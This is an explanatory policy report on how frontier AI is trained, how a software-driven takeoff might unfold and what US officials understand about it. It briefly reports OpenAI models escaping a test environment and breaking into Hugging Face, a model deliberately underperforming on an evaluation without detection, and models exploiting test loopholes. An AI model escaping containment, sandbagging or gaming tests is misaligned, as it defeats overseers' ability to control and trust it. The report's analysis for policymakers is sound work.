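# What the US government understands about frontier AI training and takeoff, and how it could understand more

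## How is frontier AI made, and what does an official need to know about it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Such a model can write an essay, fix a computer program, answer a graduate-level chemistry question or operate a web browser, whereas most software does one job. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading models and are usually the first to use them. What US officials know about the technology therefore depends heavily on what those companies tell them, and on whether anyone in government can judge if the information is correct.

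Officials need to know what frontier AI can do, how companies are building it and where it is heading, and their knowledge has to be current enough to act on. This is usually called situational awareness. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it as the ability to monitor new capabilities and risks and to understand their implications. Information has to reach the government, someone there has to be able to judge it, and the government has to be ready to act on it. CNAS treats readiness separately, under policy agility and incident response, but it is included here because a warning is useless if nobody is prepared to act on it. Any one of these three parts can fail on its own. For example, an agency may receive an excellent test report that none of its staff can evaluate, or it may hire excellent staff but not get them the information they need.

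The making of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows where information about a frontier model can be found. It is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but safety problems during its development led the company to publish more than usual about how it was made.

### Data and computing power

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides frontier AI development into stages, beginning with data. Developers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. The first stage of training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

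OpenAI told reporters that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, in its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An outsider can see that a data centre of this size exists. It is harder to see what the chips inside are doing on a given day, and harder still to learn what data the model was trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long safety document released with the model, describes the training data in one sentence, as diverse datasets that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

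### Pre-training

The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After billions or trillions of examples, the model becomes a base model, which has a great deal of general knowledge but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

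This is probably the most important technical fact for a policymaker, because it means nobody wrote the model's behaviour. An auditor of ordinary software can ask to see the line of code that approves a loan. A language model is a vast collection of numbers, with no line that corresponds to refusing to help with a bomb. A company's promise that its model will not do something therefore rests on how training went and what the tests found.

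Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new pre-training run among the business secrets that disclosure could reveal to competitors. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep quiet about a run until they have a product to sell.

### Post-training

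Developers then make the base model useful by training it further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and an automatic signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Sometimes the signal is based on which answers people preferred. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can run enormous numbers of attempts without a person marking each one. This is also how models learn to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

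Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, and less from size alone. An official who watches only for bigger pre-training runs will miss a growing share of progress.

A security incident disrupted Astra's post-training. In July 2026 other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. An outsider probably could not have detected either delay without being told. The break-in happened during testing, so a government that starts monitoring a product only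 when it goes on sale would have started too late.

### Safety testing

Developers don't write a model's abilities into it, so they have to discover them. In early August, OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the level its safety policy calls Critical for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached it until 1 September.

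OpenAI needed weeks of work to establish what Astra could do. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI worried that those flaws had been in Astra's training data, in which case the score would not be evidence of skill, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's experts then tested it against a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

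Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected. Published results can also change. OpenAI revised the system card on three dates in September, once to correct health scores that came from a misconfigured test. OpenAI deserves credit for doing so openly, but anyone who filed the launch-day version has the wrong health scores.

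From this, the public learns only about the tests the company chose to run and describe. Government testers can learn more. Charnock and colleagues report that the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier AI (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026) has had access to non-public versions of some OpenAI and Anthropic safeguards.

### Internal deployment

A company can use a model for its own work well before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on the subject, starts from the premise that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them.

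Definitions vary. Much of the literature covers only models available exclusively to their developer, but Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not the public can use it too. The narrower definition no longer covers a model once it is released, even though the company may go on using it to build the next one. The broader definition seems more useful to a government because this internal work would drive a takeoff, a sharp acceleration in AI progress as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI.

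Astra had to pass tests of whether it stayed within its authorised limits before OpenAI's staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted access for a period before wider use as a coding agent. Its account of this is three paragraphs long and gives no dates or figure for how much work the model did. Anthropic disclosed somewhat more about its Mythos Preview model. It says its staff used the model widely late in development and became four times as productive on average.

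*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares internal AI use with drug testing. A pharmaceutical company must send trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, while information about internal AI use comes out when the company chooses to release it. California and the European Union require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information companies should disclose. At the federal level, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying in August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra.

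So the version a company uses internally may be ahead of anything an official can try, and outsiders usually cannot tell by how much. In November, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The wording leaves room for an earlier, unreleased model at the same level, but outsiders cannot check whether one existed.

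### Release

Release, the stage that everyone sees, can also mislead. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow within days. It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. An official with an ordinary subscription who asked Astra to attack a browser would therefore mostly have been refused, and might have concluded that Astra was incapable of it.

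What a model can do may still vary after release, because performance also depends on how much computing power the model gets when someone uses it. A model that reasons for longer before answering tends to do better on hard problems. A company with plenty of chips can presumably give its own model more computing power than most customers can afford.

The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, also affects how well a model performs. It controls which tools the model can use and what it retains from one step to the next. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 13.3% on a set of puzzles with the test's official harness. With the same weights but two settings changed, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, it scored 38.3%.

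### How quickly a briefing goes out of date

Those puzzles come from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of small, unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The player isn't given instructions or told the goal, and has to explore, work out the rules and win, preferably in few moves.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier system scored below 1% on it, according to Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The early scores below come from Buntz and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

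| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Best at launch, maximum reasoning effort |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Semi-private games |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | Harness not listed |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | High reasoning effort only |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private games, Standard harness, maximum effort |
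| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private games, Provider Adapter harness, high effort |

The last two rows show results for the same model on the same day. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so 62.7% is the figure to compare across companies. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter, which lets the model use the memory features its maker designed for it. Both numbers are real, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post opens with the 99.9% and the claim that the model "saturates" the test. An official who received only that post would not have enough information to judge the score or the claim.

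Even on the stricter figure, the best score went from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. A briefing from May would have said that AI could barely begin the test, and four months later it would have been wrong. ARC Prize itself had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines, but Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation also warns against reading too much into this result, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Other capabilities may not be improving this fast, but any statement that AI cannot do something needs to include a date.

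### AGI and superintelligence

On the day those scores appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. ARC Prize, which had just recorded the 99.9% score, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

They may not have been disagreeing about Astra, because each organisation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. The term loosely means AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. ARC Prize means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition is based on economic work, and the puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets it, as EconoTimes (2026) noted in an article on the two results. A model could plausibly meet either definition and fail the other. Abilities are also uneven. In February, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that answered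 expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. The date on which AI "matches" people therefore depends on which tasks are compared.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People disagree even more about this definition, including how far is "far", which work counts, and whether doing ordinary expert work a thousand times faster would qualify. Superintelligence would also be hard to test for, because outside fields like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, the people judging the AI's work would be less capable than the AI.

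An official who hears either word should ask the speaker which definition they mean and what result would show they were wrong. A law or contingency plan that takes effect "when AGI arrives" needs its own measurable trigger. Otherwise, when it takes effect will depend on whose definition prevails. Federal terminology will not help, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's official term for all AI, including spam filters.

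## What is takeoff, and could it be seen coming?

Takeoff could begin once AI is good enough at the research that improves AI, even if it can't match people at everything. It could therefore begin before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. Companies already use AI heavily in this research. Researchers disagree about whether the gains will build on each other faster than further progress gets harder, and the answer largely determines how much warning a government would have.

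### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea of takeoff in 1965. He thought that a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design a better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

In practice, the loop would start when a company trains a model that can do some of its researchers' work, such as writing code and running experiments, and sets many copies of it to work at once. The copies would help find better training methods, better data or cheaper ways of running models. The company would use these to build its next model, which would be better at research or cost less to run. It would then have more copies, and more capable ones, for the next round.

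A company can use software improvements in its research almost immediately, on chips it already owns. Improving or adding hardware requires factories, data centres and power supplies, which take years to build. Most of the recent debate is therefore about whether software gains alone could drive a takeoff. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that such a takeoff would complicate regulation, because many proposed rules use computing power to decide which models to watch. Capability could rise very quickly while the number of chips stayed the same.

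Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people, but their chips could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once the paper allows for error.

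That assumes an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need so much per task that 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the computing power needed per task to fall quickly afterwards.

### A simple model

Eth and Davidson reduce much of the question to one number, r. If AI does all the research and the company gets no new hardware, r is the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. A doubling of software capability means that the same chips can do twice as much research, not that the AI scores twice as high on a test.

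If r is 2, one doubling of cumulative effort produces two doublings of software. A single software doubling then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so the work takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. For any value of r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

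The table below starts from a first doubling of six months. The numbers are illustrative and are not a forecast.

| Software doubling | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| All five | about 17 | 30 | about 59 |

In both columns, five doublings make the software 32 times as capable, as the model defines capability, but they take a year and a half in one column and five years in the other.

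Now suppose r is 2 and the government receives reports three months late. During the first doubling, the software improves by half a doubling before the report arrives. By the fifth, it improves by more than two doublings, so the report describes software less than a quarter as capable as the company's current software. A quarterly report that works well today could become nearly useless even if the procedure stays the same and everyone follows the rules.

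The starting speed matters as well as r. Eth and Davidson use a first doubling time of one month in their example, because full automation would add so many researchers at once. Five doublings would then take about ten months even if r is 0.7, which is less time than in the r = 2 column above. An official who hears that the loop will "fizzle" should therefore ask how fast it will be at the start.

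With r = 2 and a first doubling that takes six months, later doublings get shorter so quickly that the model gives infinite progress after about 20 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field believes this would happen. At some point r has to fall, if only because software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress would come first. The model also leaves out shortages of data and computing power, and time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

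### What could slow the loop

Training time is one problem. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more, but the fourth and fifth doublings in the r = 2 column are each shorter than that. A company could avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model through post-training or by finding ways to train faster, but it is unclear how much time either would save.

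Ord's paper is mainly about this delay, which he calls the generation time because it is how long it takes to go once round the loop. He shows that progress cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, if capability A improves at a rate of A log A, it grows as a double exponential. So a minimum generation time would rule out reaching infinity in a finite time, but it would not by itself make takeoff slow, since each new model could still be a bigger jump than the last.

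The sceptics' best argument, I think it is fair to call it, concerns computing power for experiments.

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would have to wait their turn. Running them would also use some of those chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

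Whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a very large model. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that it could not, as Chan and colleagues accept. If small experiments are informative enough, computing power is a much weaker bottleneck. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. AI might therefore discover excellent new methods that aren't useful until more chips are available.

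A lack of data could slow AI progress in some fields more than others. A computer can check answers in programming and mathematics, but checking one in biology usually requires a laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow areas than across the board. AI could become far better at optimising algorithms while remaining mediocre at much economically important work.

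AI may also be unable to do some parts of research, such as choosing which problems are worth the effort, and these parts would increasingly limit how fast research moves. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits the whole. If some code uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency, for instance, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Eth and Davidson reply that people would move to whatever AI could not do. Once AI handled 95% of tasks, human researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. That would help with tasks that more people can speed up, but probably less with tasks that need a rare talent, such as good research judgement.

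### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, is plausible enough for governments to prepare for now. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They worry that capabilities could outpace society's ability to adapt, that people could lose control of AI systems, and that whoever had the best systems could escape the usual checks on power.

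The paper makes two extrapolations. The first is that AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. It relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that AI can complete about half the time. The result is very sensitive to how quickly that horizon doubles. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, a time horizon of 12 hours. If that doubles every four months, the recent rate Anthropic gives, it would reach about nine months of full-time work by mid-2028, but at the older rate of every seven months it would reach about five weeks. METR's tasks are also mostly cleaner than a real research project, so neither figure shows that AI could run a laboratory.

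The second extrapolation estimates how fast AI would progress after full automation. It uses an r of about 1.4, the average of earlier estimates from three areas of AI research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain this is. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, where progress would slow down. The underlying data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from hardware. But most estimates omit post-training, which could make r too low. The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles output, because researchers duplicate each other's work.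 If doubling the researchers exactly doubled output and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

Cunningham and colleagues start from the present, before full automation. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computing power. To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three quantities together, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

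- **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They estimate this at 6.5.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** This is the unknown. It has to be more than 1/6.5, so one extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. To estimate how near the threshold is, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 points gained since February 2025, which gives 9% per point. They think even this is too high, because the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the effect is growing.

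The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The same paper lists another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. The most reasonable reading seems to be that the threshold has not yet been reached, though the margin is narrow. Chan and colleagues cite this work, agree that the threshold has not been reached, and say newer systems are probably approaching it.

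Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a test of speeding up a small model's training code, Claude achieved a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. However, these tasks have a fixed goal and an easy way to check success, and Anthropic says people still have a large advantage in choosing goals.

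Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if Claude took over a quarter of the tasks, the pace of progress might hardly change if the experiments took just as long.

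Anthropic has not attributed a sustained doubling of its overall pace to AI. It estimated that a doubling would require a boost to staff productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of staff work would be enough. If that is right, a true fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to a doubling, which is partly why the accuracy of a staff survey matters.

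### How fast do forecasters expect it to be?

Forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different events. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about what AI could do, so it could come true even if growth in effective compute doesn't triple.

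In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that, after full automation, there is about a 60% chance that software gains would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. Bengio and colleagues treat a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030, without giving probabilities in their summary. Even the superforecasters' 8% is high enough to justify some government preparation.

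### Which signs would be visible?

Fast progress doesn't prove that a takeoff has begun. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That change in training methods is enough to explain the faster progress.

Conversely, AI improvements can start to compound before the overall pace has visibly changed, much as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to replace itself, and gains compound from one development cycle to the next.

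The most useful signs therefore concern the causes of progress, and companies hold most of that information.

| Sign | What it would help to show | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| How much each better model raises researchers' output | Whether the loop is near the point of sustaining itself | No, except in surveys that companies choose to publish |
| How research computing is split between AI workers, experiments and final training | Whether AI labour is growing and whether experiments limit it | Barely; there are a few scattered figures |
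| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | How fast software is improving | Partly; estimates since 2024 are uncertain |
| Time between successive internal models | Whether the loop is getting shorter | No; outsiders see only release dates |
| Benchmark scores | Whether progress is speeding up | Yes, usually after release |
| New data centres and chip supply | Whether more hardware could explain a speed-up | Largely |
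| Progress in fields where results are slow to check | Whether an acceleration is broad or narrow | Yes, but late |

One of those scattered figures came from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Without the starting share, an outsider can't tell whether the resulting share is small or large.

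Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret even a large jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) examines Anthropic's internal ECI figures and finds that the company's estimated rate of improvement rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4 when measured from Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, but only to 28.8 when measured from Opus 4.5. AI-assisted research might have caused the jump, but the same analysis cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models. If the model's size explains the jump, the faster pace could be temporary. Anthropic knows how much computing power it used to train the model, which would do much to settle the question, but the outside analyst had only the leaked information and a graph.

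## What does the executive branch understand?

Federal officials have some information that outside analysts lack, because companies brief the White House and some let government testers examine safeguards that aren't public. It is harder to find out how officials interpret this information. Parts of the executive branch seem to understand fairly well what frontier AI can do in cybersecurity. There is much less evidence that they understand how companies train frontier models, or how much AI research the companies have automated.

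### What national security practitioners expect

The best evidence on officials' beliefs comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports how 111 national security practitioners answered about 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Many had worked at the Pentagon, the State Department or the White House.

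IST asked about "AGI-like" systems, which have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems, which significantly surpass people in all domains.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 63% expect them by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will ASI-like systems follow? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before an AGI-like system? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical; only 5% very confident |
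| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| How much catastrophic risk should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

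Most of these people therefore expect AI to match humans in every field within about six years, though the rest of the government may not.

The typical respondent expected about five years between AGI-like and ASI-like systems. That seems slower than some of the estimates in the previous section, such as Davidson and Houlden's. The respondents may have had good reasons to expect a slower takeoff, such as a shortage of chips, or they may never have considered the feedback loop. The published answers don't show which.

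The loss-of-control figure is difficult to interpret because "outside human control" could mean anything from a single agent escaping a test environment to humanity losing control for good. The break-in at Hugging Face in the same month nearly met the first definition. Different readings could also explain why the answers clustered at the high and low ends. The median was 33%, so the typical respondent thought AI probably would not operate outside human control within ten years. But at the launch event Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that it would, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

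In the foreword to the survey, IST's chief executive and a retired general write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers about both the risk and their acceptable limit. Of those, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. The majority is therefore about 34 people, less than a third of the sample.

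### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations, using its professional networks and suggestions from earlier participants, and offered $150 for completing the survey. About 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. Officials who think AI is a fad were probably less likely to be invited, or to spend up to 50 minutes answering. The survey is therefore a guide to what the government's AI specialists think, and probably overstates how seriously the average official takes AI.

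It is also hard to tell how well the respondents represent the current executive branch. IST does not separate the answers of serving and former officials. The sample includes former under secretaries and retired generals as well as many people still in government, so the results could mostly reflect people who left before the current administration took office. About 13% of respondents had never worked for the government. Of those who had, 17% had worked in Congress or one of its support agencies, though some of them may also have served in the executive branch.

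The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, funded the survey and partnered with IST on it. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST says its funders do not determine its conclusions, and the published results include plenty that an advocate of a ban would not welcome, such as the 29% who lean towards speed over safety. Still, a funder's interests can influence the choice of questions and who agrees to answer them.

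IST began collecting survey answers shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and stopped before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its own models after that. The survey therefore can't be read as the government's reaction to those incidents, and respondents might well give higher figures for loss of control today.

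Finally, IST measured beliefs and did not test knowledge. Respondents reported their own familiarity with advanced AI concepts. There is also a small reason to treat the forecasts carefully, which is that 17 people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a later year for a 10% chance of AGI than for a 50% chance. IST kept these people's central dates and dropped their other dates.

### Can the government check what companies claim?

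Respondents often criticized their own profession. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had years earlier. IST reports near-universal agreement that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress.

However, IST had asked people to name the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, which assumes there is one. The question was optional, so people who saw no gap could skip it. Some of those who answered also saw errors in both directions. One said leaders overestimate what AI can do in the near future while underestimating how hard it is to integrate into military equipment. A few dismissed AGI as a concept that companies define to attract investment.

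Several respondents also said that the government cannot independently verify how AI systems will behave before it uses them for critical military work. They blamed years of low spending on testing, and said that the shortage of technical staff leaves officials dependent on the companies whose claims they need to judge. Cybersecurity Dive presented this as one of the survey's key findings, but it comes from the same open question, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how many people raised it. CAISI does test frontier models, so the more plausible complaint is that the government's independent capacity is too small, or does not reach the officials who decide whether to use a system.

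### What Biden's advisers expected

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, have described the Biden administration's thinking on the record.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalls a small group who arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would drive AI progress. They relied on 2020 research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, and the release of GPT-3 the same year strengthened their view. The group spent 2021 and 2022 pressing for controls on advanced chip exports to China, which the administration introduced in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

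This is good evidence that a few people understood one important fact about training very early, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Buchanan says the case for the controls did not depend on AGI, because the administration could also point to the chips' use in nuclear weapons work and code-breaking. An official who thought AGI was nonsense could have supported the policy for those reasons.

By 2025 Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely to arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. That is earlier than the IST respondents' median of 2032, though their median was for "AGI-like" AI, which is not the same as "transformative" AI. He disclosed in the ChinaTalk interview that he now advises Anthropic, which forecasts rapid progress. But he held the main part of his view, that more computing power would keep producing better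 AI, before he entered government.

In January 2025, with three days left in office, Sullivan warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the next few years would determine whether AI leads to catastrophe. He was struck that AI, unlike nuclear weapons or space technology, was being developed by private companies, outside government control and security clearances. He thought the government and the companies would need "a new model of relationship", but could not yet say what it should be.

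Much of that article is the reporters' paraphrase, and it reveals little about what Sullivan knew of training or research automation. It does make the administration's priority clear, since the reporters write that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to keeping China from winning. Sullivan has since written about AI and geopolitics with Tal Feldman, who worked on AI in the same administration. Their article sets out eight scenarios for competition with China, according to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*.

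### DeepSeek as a test

If the administration cared most about its lead over China, its officials should have known roughly how large that lead was. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that appeared to match leading American models at a lower cost.

At a conference that June, Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, described the government's surprise. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had met senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before it released its first reasoning model, and had told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek's model arrived five months later.

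So the time estimate was right, but Mulligan said neither OpenAI nor the officials had expected a Chinese lab to catch up first.

A company's lead over its nearest rival is easy to confuse with its lead over China. The lead over the nearest rival is an estimate of how soon somebody will catch up, but it doesn't identify the rival, which matters a great deal to a president's advisers. If officials assumed that the nearest rival was American, they could have understood every word of the briefing and still taken "four to six months" to mean a longer lead over China than the company had.

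OpenAI was also a poor source on this question. It knew its own models extremely well, but it presumably knew only what any outsider could learn about DeepSeek. To find out how close a Chinese lab is, a government needs its own intelligence and people who can read Chinese technical papers. Officials may have had both. Mulligan gives a company's account, and a company that did not anticipate a competitor has some reason to say that nobody did.

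The kind of advance also matters, because export controls can limit how many chips a rival has but cannot stop its researchers from copying a method once they know it works. OpenAI's breakthrough was in post-training, and DeepSeek worked out how to reproduce it. Mike Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told The Washington Times that controls give engineers a reason to look for other routes. Sullivan's interview with Axios, published just before DeepSeek's release, also included a warning that once one country makes a huge advance, others will soon match it. So people in Washington could imagine China catching up quickly, even if the timing was a shock.

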